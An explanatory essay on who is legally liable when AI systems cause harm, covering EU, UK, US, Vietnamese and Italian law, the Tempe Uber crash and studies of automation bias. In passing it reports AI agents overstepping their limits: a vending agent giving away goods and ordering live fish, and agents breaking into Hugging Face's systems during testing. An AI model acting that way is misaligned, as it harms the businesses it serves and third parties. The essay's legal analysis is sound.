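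Article 25 allows a contract to assign the duties differently only in the case of rebranding. In the first three cases, the original developer stops being the provider of that system but must give the new provider the information and technical access it needs. The developer doesn't have to help if it clearly stated that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can say this in one line of its terms of use, and the hospital would then have a provider's duties without the documents it needs to fulfil them.

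Companies that supply a model, tool or other component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with its developer on what information and help they will provide. The Act exempts free, open-source components that anyone can download, but not general-purpose AI models. A small medical software firm may still get little from such an agreement if it depends on a model from a much larger company.

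None of Article 25 applies yet. It takes effect with the other high-risk duties, in August 2028 for medical devices such as the sepsis alarm. Suppliers of general-purpose models already have duties of their own, including giving documentation to the companies that build on those models. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute explained that the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, a year after they began.

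### Software as a product

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2024) imposes strict liability, so an injured person need not show that anyone was careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers older products. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that any substantial modification or update after the deadline may bring an older product under the new rules. The new directive's recitals support this for substantial modifications, but an ordinary update probably isn't enough.

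The new Directive treats software as a product whether it runs on a hospital's own computers or in the cloud. The sepsis vendor counts as its manufacturer. Anyone who develops a product for their own use also counts as a manufacturer, so a European hospital that built its own alarm could face the same claims as a commercial vendor.

Component makers are liable too. If the vendor had built its alarm on another company's language model and a defect in that model made the alarm unsafe, the family of a patient who died could claim against either company. The model's supplier would avoid liability if it proved that the fault lay in the vendor's design or instructions.

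Information is not a product, so the Directive does not cover the content of an e-book or a media file. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* adds that product liability does not extend to a bad career tip from a language model. Financial loss from such a tip would fall outside the Directive anyway, because the Directive covers only certain kinds of damage. Physical harm from a chatbot's advice is a harder case, because the chatbot is software but its answer looks like information.

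### When a sepsis alarm is defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider what the public at large is entitled to expect, along with the product's purpose, its instructions and the ways people will foreseeably use it. For a product meant to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to prevent it. The European Parliament and Council give the example of a smoke alarm.

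A single missed case is unlikely to prove that a sepsis alarm is defective. An alarm that misses four cases in ten may be as good as anyone can make it, even though the same miss rate would plainly make a smoke alarm defective. The public also has no settled expectation of how well a sepsis alarm should perform, since most patients don't know that such alarms exist.

The family would have a better argument if the alarm caught 60 per cent of cases in the teaching hospital but only 35 per cent in the community hospital where the patient died. The vendor might reply that its instructions warned that it had tested the alarm only in large hospitals. But a warning alone cannot make a defective product safe, and a vendor that sold the alarm to a group with several small hospitals could foresee its use there.

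Courts must also take account of a product's ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable if that behaviour causes harm, so the vendor could not defend itself by saying the model had changed on its own. However, releasing a better version does not by itself make the old one defective. Epic's first sepsis model, which some hospitals kept using after the second came out, did not become defective just because a newer version existed.

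A court may find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. This reasoning suits pacemakers from a faulty batch better than machine-learning systems, because the same version of an alarm can work well in one hospital and badly in another.

### What the family has to prove

The family must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The vendor has most of the evidence about the alarm. Once the family has shown that its claim is plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, including documents the vendor must compile for the purpose. The family might ask for the version in use that night and the test results for small hospitals. If the vendor refuses to comply with the order, the court presumes that the alarm was defective.

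The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. From August 2028, a breach of the AI Act's accuracy or logging requirements could trigger this presumption. Until then, the family would have to rely on other safety law, such as the rules on medical devices.

Causation may be harder to prove, because sepsis also kills patients whom doctors treat promptly. Suppose 20 per cent of patients die when treatment starts on time and 30 per cent die when a missed alert delays it. Out of 100 delayed patients, 30 die, of whom 20 would have died anyway. If delay never saves anyone, the chance that the missed alert caused a particular death is

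(30 − 20) / 30 = 1/3

A court that required proof on the balance of probabilities would reject all 30 claims, although ten of those patients would have lived without the delay. The chance that delay caused any given death would exceed one half only if delay more than doubled the death rate.

When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the Directive requires the family to show only that the causal link is likely, not to explain how the model works. The text doesn't define "likely", and a chance of one in three may still fall short. A different presumption could help more, because the outcome could depend on who has to prove causation. If the family has established a defect, and the damage is of a kind that typically fits that defect, the court presumes the causal link. A death from sepsis that nobody treated in time fits a silent alarm well. The vendor could cite the same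 one-in-three figure to rebut the presumption, and a national court would have to decide whether that was enough.

The vendor cannot reduce what it owes the family by showing that a nurse or doctor also made a mistake. It may be able to recover some of the money from others afterwards.

### Why "the defect arose later" often fails

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. This was fair to a firm that sold a sound ladder which someone later damaged, but it is less fair when the seller can keep changing the product after the sale. The new Directive keeps this defence except where the defect comes from software, missing safety updates or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has such control if it can still send updates.

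| What went wrong with the alarm | Can the vendor say the defect arose later? |
|---|---|
| The vendor's update made it miss more cases | No |
| The patients changed and the vendor sent no update | Probably not, if the alarm needed one to stay safe |
| The hospital group never installed a safety update | Probably yes |
| The hospital group retrained the model without the vendor's consent | Probably yes, and the group may now count as the manufacturer |

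The second row is the most open to dispute. The wording of the Directive's article favours the family, because it refers to updates "necessary to maintain safety", which could include retraining after a distribution shift. But the recital explaining the article deals mainly with cybersecurity and adds that manufacturers have no general obligation to provide updates, so a vendor could argue that the rule covers security patches, not retraining.

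Computer Weekly notes that training an AI on its own data could make a company liable as a manufacturer. The Directive imposes this liability only for substantial modifications made outside the original manufacturer's control. If a hospital tunes a sepsis model on its past patients' data in a way the vendor planned for and authorised, the vendor should remain responsible. A hospital that exported the model and retrained it for children would be much more exposed to liability.

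The vendor can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible while the alarm was under its control. What the vendor itself knew is irrelevant. Researchers have published so much on sepsis models doing worse at new sites that a vendor who didn't test for this would struggle to use the defence. Member states may abolish the defence for particular kinds of product.

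### What the Directive leaves out

The right to compensation under the Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. It doesn't cover discrimination, breaches of privacy or purely financial losses by themselves. Someone rejected for a job or a loan by a biased tool therefore usually has no claim under the Directive and has to rely on discrimination or data protection law.

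Only natural persons can claim, so the hospital group could not recover its own losses under these rules, but a patient injured by the software it bought could still claim. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) is therefore right about the group's losses, but not the patient's, when it concludes that software sold purely between businesses is largely outside the regime. Hugging Face could not have used these rules after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, because it is a company and because OpenAI was testing the agents, not selling them for that work.

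Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification to the product starts a new period.

Member states must write these rules into national law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), published in early November, counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Another 12 states had started, and 13 had reported no significant progress. The count leaves out Germany's act, which appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. In a state without such a law, a patient cannot rely on the Directive directly against a private company, because directives bind governments. A national court can interpret existing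 law to match the Directive only as far as that law's wording allows.

The national versions also differ, although the Directive is supposed to prevent this. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from the test for difficulties of proof, which makes it easier to meet. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that such differences could lead claimants to sue in whichever country favours them most.

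A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that German courts will be able to order disclosure from third parties, such as suppliers and the authorities that supervise products. This matters for hospitals because, in the sepsis case, the hospital group may hold the only complete record of the patient's scores, even if the family is suing only the vendor. At an April hearing, recorded in the Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026), the law professor Gerhard Wagner doubted that a national parliament could make such a rule. But the Directive's recitals list third-party disclosure among the matters it does not regulate, which suggests that Germany was free to make one.

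### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who had to prove that someone was at fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The proposal could have helped the rejected job applicant because it covered more than physical injury and property damage. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

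The European Parliament debated reviving the withdrawn AI liability rules on 22 October 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Socialist vice-president Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and asked for a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, the technology Commissioner, had taken a similar view of the Act at a summit in Dublin the week before. The dispute doesn't follow party lines exactly, since Uuk names Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, among those who see gaps in the law.

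Kokalari's reply does not address compensation, because even a full set of duties and fines pays nothing to the person harmed. Her point about timing is stronger, because the high-risk duties have not started and no court has yet applied the new product rules. The charger comparison is also weaker than it seems, because the new Directive already covers AI that physically injures someone. The gap is in cases of discrimination, financial loss, and harm to companies from another company's experiments. A short law on those cases would answer the critics better than reviving the whole proposal.

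### The United Kingdom

The UK still uses the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which came from the old EU rules. The Act judges a product by the safety people could expect when the producer supplied it, which fits poorly with software that changes afterwards. The Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, has a consultation running from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. *Product liability* proposes to treat software and AI systems as products however people receive them. It also proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with exceptional difficulties of evidence. Producers would keep their existing defences, updated for digital products.

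The Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to legislate. Northern Ireland has to adopt the EU Directive under its post-Brexit arrangements, although Eversheds Sutherland found no significant progress by September. A patient in Belfast may therefore have a stronger claim over the same alarm than a patient in Manchester for some years.

### The United States

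American product liability is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a mother sued the foundation behind a pretrial risk-scoring tool after a man released in New Jersey was accused of killing her son. A federal appeals court held that the tool was not a product, partly because information and recommendations are not products. The vendor of a sepsis score could make the same argument.

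A federal judge in Florida took a different approach in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a 14-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot. She allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed, but not claims about the ideas expressed in it. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury or appeals court tested her reasoning. Neither decision binds courts across the country.

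FDA clearance is unlikely to protect the sepsis vendor from such claims. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed injured people to sue over a device cleared through the 510(k) route, because that review does not establish that a device is safe. The court later gave much more protection to makers of devices with full premarket approval.

The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is narrower. It stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, but the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case.

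### Should a licensed person sign for an AI system?

Under all these laws, the company usually pays. An engineer of record also risks losing their licence, and some people want the same for AI. Warden, in *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation*, points out that California began licensing civil engineers only after a dam collapse killed around 400 people in 1928, while software engineers can deploy deadly code with far less accountability. Requiring a signature would identify a responsible person before anything went wrong and let a licensing board act before anyone was hurt, as Missouri's board could have done over the Hyatt Regency drawings.

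The main difficulty is deciding what the signature would mean. A structural engineer's signature certifies that a design meets a code. In *Thought Experiments for Understanding the Legality of Machine Learning in Structural Engineering*, Naser (2026) imagines two engineers who use machine learning to design identical steel connections. One checks the results with hand calculations, states where the model is valid and explains each decision to override it. The other copies the output of a vendor's website after a few spot checks. Naser argues that a court would judge the first engineer by the ordinary standard for professional negligence, while the second could face strict liability and an accusation of "plan stamping".

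Someone signing for a sepsis alarm could not check its scores by hand, as the careful engineer would check a design, because no hand calculation gives the right score for a patient. The signer would have to certify something narrower, such as that the vendor tested this version in each kind of hospital where it will run, that it met a minimum standard agreed beforehand, and that someone is collecting outcomes. This would still be useful, because the Hyatt's engineers lost their licences over checks they had not made, and a board could judge a missing test in much the same way.

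Warden also objects that software designs keep changing, whereas builders agree on a skyscraper's design before they start. Another of Naser's examples suggests how to handle such changes. Sensors in an office building produce a daily risk index, and staff must call the engineer if it passes 0.65 during a special event. Furniture moves keep setting off false alarms, so the engineer raises the limit to 0.70. In one version, a formal revision applies the new limit only to brief rises and keeps the rule about special events. In the other, the engineer sends a short email and staff take 0.70 as the only rule, so they don't call when heavy equipment at a conference pushes the index to 0.68.

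A signature for the sepsis alarm could cover one version, one sensitivity setting and a stated group of hospitals. Any change that needed a new approval would also need a new signature. This is practical if the vendor retrains the model once a year, but with monthly updates the signer would be under pressure to approve them as a matter of routine.

The objection about power is harder to answer. Warden notes that an executive who wants to release a dangerous product can overrule the engineer or hire another. A law like Missouri's helps somewhat, because the replacement would also have to risk losing a licence. EU medical device law already offers some protection by requiring manufacturers to have a qualified person responsible for regulatory compliance, who checks devices before release and whom the company may not penalise for doing the job properly. But the company chooses and pays this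 person, who has no licensing board to back a refusal.

Warden would give each project a single owner who can veto unsafe decisions and put objections in writing, so that later lawsuits are more likely to succeed. The new disclosure rules would make those written objections more useful, because a European court could order the vendor to produce them. A written warning that the alarm failed in small hospitals would help the family show a defect and make it very hard for the vendor to claim that nobody could have discovered the problem.

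Only the person who signs would need a licence. Licensing everyone who writes code would be impractical. Warden puts the number of software engineers in the United States at about two million, ten times the number of civil engineers, and many software engineers are self-taught. He suggests starting in fields that already have strong regulation, such as health and transport. The vendor would also have to remain liable; otherwise, it could pay a junior employee to sign and take the blame. The signer of a general-purpose model would not know where customers would use it or which tests would be enough, so for now the signature would certify very little.

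## What operators and supervising staff answer for

The operator decides where an AI system will run, which the developer who signed off on it can often only guess. In a hospital, for example, the operator chooses the wards, sets the alarm's sensitivity and draws up the night rota. Laws differ widely on what duties come with this control, and on how much of the blame can pass to the nurse, clerk or test driver who was supposed to be watching the system.

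### The operator's duties under Article 26

The European Commission's *Article 26* reproduces the AI Act's rules for operators of high-risk systems. Operators must use the system according to the developer's instructions. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support those people. An operator that controls the input data must also make sure it is relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose.

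The operator must then monitor the system. If the hospital group has reason to think its sepsis alarm may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the alarm and tell the supervising authority and the vendor or distributor without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the vendor, then the importer or distributor and the authority. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

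These duties leave the operator a lot of discretion. The Act preserves the operator's freedom to organise its own staff, so nothing in Article 26 limits how many alerts one nurse may have to answer. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also much shorter than the three years an injured person has to sue under the new product liability rules. A family that learns a year after a death that an alarm failed to sound might find that the hospital has lawfully deleted the scores, unless another law, such as the rules on medical records, required it to keep them.

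Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on those workers. For the uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment, operators must also tell people that the system makes or helps to make decisions about them. This second rule would not cover a patient monitored by a sepsis alarm that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. An operator that breaches Article 26 risks the same maximum fine as a developer, but its duties start as late as the developer's.

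### When the operator chooses the tools

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the AI Act fits AI agents poorly because it assumes that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each party has a distinct role. The paper describes an experiment in which Anthropic let its model Claude run a small vending machine. The first version lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. A later version, with better models and oversight tools, did much better in Anthropic's offices. But at the headquarters of the Wall Street Journal, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

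Good results in the developer's office therefore did not reliably predict results in the customer's office. Operators of agents choose the tools and permissions as well as the location. A hospital that lets an agent read patient records risks a misleading summary, but if it also lets the agent order drugs, it risks poisoning someone. Article 26 has no separate rule on which tools and permissions an operator may grant, and a developer's instructions for a general-purpose agent can easily leave that choice to the customer. Many agents also fall outside the Act's high-risk category, so Article 26 doesn't apply to them. The case for giving operators heavier duties rests on their control over these risks and the gaps in Article 26.

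The objection to stricter duties is that operators cannot inspect the model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing information gaps between the company that makes the model, the company that builds a system on it and the operator. A clinic with forty staff cannot find out whether an agent will misuse a tool once in 10,000 tasks. Stricter duties would make the clinic answer for a weakness it could not detect or fix.

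That reply is convincing about the model's behaviour but much less convincing about permissions, because a clinic can decide whether an agent may order drugs without looking inside the model. The clinic can ask what would happen if the agent used each of its tools in the worst possible way, remove the tools the agent doesn't need, and cap what it can spend. The clinic could fairly answer for those limits, and the developer for how the model behaves within them.

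The operator also needs a way to stop the agent. Perez warns that a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere, as when a hospital shuts down an agent whose drug orders have already reached the pharmacy. Perez also analyzed incidents in which a stop was possible but nobody made one. Those involving agents or physical harms mostly lacked the technical means to stop, while those involving informational, economic or societal harms mostly lacked the legal or institutional authority. An operator can therefore do little to fulfill a duty to oversee an agent if it bought the agent without a working off switch.

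### Vietnam makes the operator pay first

Article 29 of Vietnam's AI law, which took effect on 1 March 2026, requires the operator of a high-risk system to compensate an injured person even if the operator followed the rules in managing, operating and using the system (VGP, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026, the government's English translation). The operator is exempt only if the injured person intentionally caused all of the damage, or if the damage resulted from force majeure or an emergency. The injured person's carelessness is not a listed exemption. If a hacker caused the harm, the hacker owes the compensation, and an operator or provider that was at fault for letting the hacker in is jointly liable.

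After paying, the operator may seek reimbursement from the provider, the developer or another party, but the translations differ on whether this requires an agreement. VGP's version makes the right "subject to any agreement between the parties", which suggests that the right exists unless a contract limits it. The Official Gazette's translation, in Viet Nam News' *law on artificial intelligence part 3*, grants it only "if there is an agreement". On that reading, a hospital whose purchase contract has no reimbursement clause bears the whole loss. Legal 500's *Who Pays When An AI System Causes Harm Despite Compliance?* (2026) also treats an agreement as necessary. It advises operators to specify in the contract when reimbursement is due, which amounts it covers and who must produce the logs.

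The rule helps injured people, who need only identify the organisation that used the system, usually the one they dealt with. That organisation can buy insurance, which the law encourages, and has a reason to be careful with a dangerous system. But a small clinic may have to pay for a fault it could not have found, and may be unable to get a reimbursement clause from a large supplier.

The rule also covers fewer systems than it first appears to. The government's list of high-risk systems took effect on 15 August, according to LuatVietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). It has 46 systems, most of them related to transport, according to Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems* (2026). The healthcare entries cover only surgical robots and similar systems that support surgery, so the sepsis alarm appears to fall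 outside the list.

Many entries apply only where no person approves the output. Automated lending, for example, is on the list if the loan is large enough and the system makes the final decision without a credit officer's independent approval. A bank can therefore avoid strict liability by having an officer approve each loan, which protects borrowers if the officer reads the files. But the bank could also avoid it by paying one officer to click "approve" 300 times a day without reading them, although the requirement that approval be "independent" would give a regulator some basis for objecting.

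Operators of listed systems that were already running on 15 August must comply before 1 September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance, and before 1 March 2027 in other sectors. The transitional rules cover "compliance obligations" and leave open whether the duty to compensate is also delayed.

### Italy adds a crime and makes claims easier

Italy's Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September 2026, makes it easier for people harmed by the use of an AI system to prove their claims, though it does not impose strict liability, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant or a third party to disclose logs, risk documents and information about human oversight. If a defendant withholds documents specified in the AI Act without good reason, the court may treat the facts alleged by the claimant as admitted. Where harm results from a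 breach of the Act, the court presumes the causal link, though the defendant can rebut this. Certified compliance with the Act is not a defence by itself.

The claimant can also ask the defendant to name its insurer. The defendant has 30 days to answer, and the claimant can then sue the insurer directly, up to the limits of the policy. Because these rules apply to claims over any use of an AI system, they could help the rejected job applicant whom product liability law leaves out. The applicant would still need a legal basis for the claim, such as discrimination.

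The decree also creates a crime, Article 437-bis of the criminal code, and Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence* sets out the penalties. Someone who intentionally omits the safety measures required when designing, training, producing or selling a high-risk system, or who omits human oversight measures, faces one to five years in prison if this endangers life or safety. Gross negligence carries a reduced sentence. Tampering with such a system carries two to six years. A professional user commits the crime only by intentionally omitting human oversight. Cyber Security 360's *IA, responsabilità penali e civili* stresses that the danger is enough, even if nobody is hurt.

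An earlier draft was harsher on operators. Under its main offence, anyone who omitted the safeguards required for professional use could face up to ten years in prison. A submission to the Camera dei deputati (2026), the lower house of Italy's parliament, criticised this offence. Agenda Digitale's *Decreto AI* explains that the law authorising the decree required criminal responsibility to reflect how much control a person actually had over the system. The final text fits that principle better, since a hospital manager who sets the staff rota has no control over the training data.

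But intent is hard to prove. A manager who abolishes the night check to save money might commit the crime, while one who leaves a single nurse to watch six wards could plead poor judgement. Understaffing the check may be just as dangerous as abolishing it, and is probably much more common.

The crime and the presumption of causation are in force but have limited effect for now, because both build on duties for high-risk systems, most of which don't yet apply under the AI Act. Until they do, the rules on disclosure and insurers will probably matter more. A second decree, in force since 23 October 2026, bars employers from leaving decisions on hiring, managing and dismissing staff entirely to software. Domani's *Decreto sull’Ai, ecco come funzioneranno i controlli su lavoro, scuola e professioni* argues that the human decision should be a real assessment, not just a formal approval. It also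 notes that software may still screen out candidates earlier.

### Britain protects the person in the driving seat

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company called an authorised self-driving entity must take responsibility for how a car drives before the car may drive itself on British roads. The safety principles behind authorisation must aim for driving at least as safe as that of careful and competent human drivers. While the car drives itself, the person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the "user-in-charge", is not criminally liable for how it drives. If the car runs a red light, the regulator takes the matter up with the company and can fine it or withdraw its authorisation. The company also commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds information it was required to supply.

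The immunity has limits. The user-in-charge must be fit to drive and is still responsible for things like insurance and the car's condition. The car can issue a "transition demand", which gives the person a set period to take over, after which the immunity ends. The company has to make sure that people will notice the demand and have enough time to respond, and that the car stays safe if they don't. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the insurer pay the injured person first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault.

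This division is more realistic than asking someone to watch an empty motorway for three hours in case the software fails, but it protects only users of authorised cars. A person using ordinary driver assistance remains the driver, as does a safety driver in a test car. The Act became law in May 2024, but on the timetable the government gave in June 2025, the immunity does not protect anyone yet. The government planned to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of passenger services from spring 2026.

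| Law | Who answers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The operator, for breaching its own duties; compensation depends on other laws | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Vietnam's AI law | The operator compensates even if it complied | In force, with transition periods for existing systems |
| Italy's Decree 160/2026 | Whoever is liable under existing law, with easier proof; professional users commit a crime only if they intentionally omit oversight | In force, but many of the underlying AI Act duties start later |
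| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act | The company for the driving; the person in the seat after failing to take over | Full implementation planned for the second half of 2027 |

### The Tempe crash, second by second

The safety driver in Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, had no such protection. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour when its sensors first detected Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

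| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | It switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It switches back to "other" and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and can no longer steer around her |
| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and begins to slow down |
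| 0.02 | The driver takes hold of the steering wheel |

The gap between 1.2 and 0.2 seconds existed because Uber had programmed the system to wait one second after detecting an emergency, so that false alarms would not make the car brake sharply. Uber relied on the driver to act during that second, but the system did not alert her until the second had passed. The car covered about four metres in the 0.2 seconds after the alert sounded, which was too little time for anyone to react.

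An attentive driver would not have needed the alert. The car first detected Herzberg from about 110 metres away. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down towards the centre console for about five seconds and looked up roughly one second before the impact. She told investigators that she had been monitoring the system's display, but the NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her.

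The NTSB gave the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's loose oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It filmed its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. It had also disabled the emergency braking system that Volvo built into the car. Volvo later ran 20 simulations with that system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

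The Arizona prosecutor declined to charge Uber in March 2019. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes an idea close to the "liability sink" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a person with only limited control over an automated system can absorb the blame in the same way, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

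One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. Many early accounts blamed them anyway. Another example is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, so pilots who were used to automated flight had to fly by hand with confusing instruments.

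The Tempe crash fits this pattern only in part. Only Vasquez faced prosecution, though she had no say in the one-second delay, the disabled brakes or the decision to leave her alone in the car. But she controlled where she looked and what she did with her phone. If she had watched the road all evening and still failed to see someone in the dark, the comparison with a crumple zone would be much closer. The person nearest a crash also doesn't always bear all the blame. In 2025, a Florida jury held Tesla partly responsible for a crash involving a distracted driver.

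Elish's idea helps people notice when someone is blamed because it is convenient, but it can't show how much blame the nearest person deserves. That depends partly on what an ordinary, conscientious person could have done in the same position, and experiments offer some evidence on this.

### Do people catch AI errors?

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms by how likely each was to show cancer. The radiologists saw a suggestion for each mammogram that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

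| Radiologists' experience | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group gave the correct grade less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. All three groups also rejected nearly one in five correct suggestions. A reviewer can therefore make the results worse. Let a be the share of the system's outputs that are correct, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer changes to something wrong. Accuracy after the review is

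a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

Review improves accuracy only if this is greater than a, which means that

a < c / (c + w)

For the most experienced radiologists, c is 0.455 and w is 0.177, so the limit is about 0.72. If the system were right 90 per cent of the time and they responded as they did in the experiment, their final grades would be right about 79 per cent of the time. Adding a person therefore isn't automatically a safeguard. This doesn't prove that hospitals should remove the radiologist, because neighbouring grades can be hard to tell apart, and a review that catches one cancer may be worth several needless follow-up scans.

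*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of a wider set of 106 experiments and reached a similar conclusion. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to improve on the better of the two where people outperformed the AI, and to fall short where the AI outperformed people. Supervision is therefore most likely to disappoint when a company has bought a system because it outperforms the company's staff.

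Explanations and training have helped people catch AI errors less than one might hope. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. On their own, the clinicians diagnosed 73 per cent correctly. When a deliberately biased model advised them, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray behind its answer, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without advice, although some of the highlights should have made the clinicians suspicious. In Pakistan, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had received 20 hours of training in AI and were free to ignore the chatbot advice they saw. Those whose advice had errors planted in three of six cases scored 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for those whose advice had none.

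Errors are also harder to notice when they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers look for a target object in cluttered images, much as a security officer searches a scan of a suitcase. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. So when an AI makes fewer errors, its supervisor can become worse at finding the ones that remain.

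Supervisors may lose some of their skill as well. In a 2025 study of four Polish centres, doctors working without AI help found a precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

Most of these experiments used written cases or stored images, and the participants knew that their mistakes wouldn't harm a patient. On a ward, a doctor can examine the patient again or ask a colleague, which should help, but may also be tired and busy with other patients. The exact percentages probably won't be the same in a hospital, but specialists, general clinicians and people trained to expect wrong advice all tended to follow it.

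### When it is fair to hold the supervisor responsible

The first condition for holding a supervisor responsible is that intervening was their job and they knew it. Perez describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, when a man fell on an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. For more than twenty minutes, riders walked past without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later. Any of the riders could have stopped it, but doing so was nobody's particular job. An operator that tells staff to "keep an eye on" an AI system risks a similar result.

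The supervisor also needs some sign that the output is wrong, enough time to act on it and a way to override the system. These conditions have to hold during an ordinary shift. If a nurse receives 60 alerts in an eight-hour shift and each takes ten minutes to check, checking them all would take ten hours. The hospital group can't fairly blame the nurse for the unchecked alerts. An override button is also of little use if managers reprimand people who press it and turn out to be mistaken.

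Safety investigators sometimes use a substitution test, which asks whether other competent people would have done the same in that position. Many drivers would lose concentration after hours in a car that drives itself, so it would be harsh to blame Vasquez for a slow reaction alone. But it is fair to blame her for having a television programme on while testing an experimental car at night, which most people can avoid. Her share of the responsibility doesn't reduce Uber's, since the company knew that drivers could become complacent and removed the second crew member anyway.

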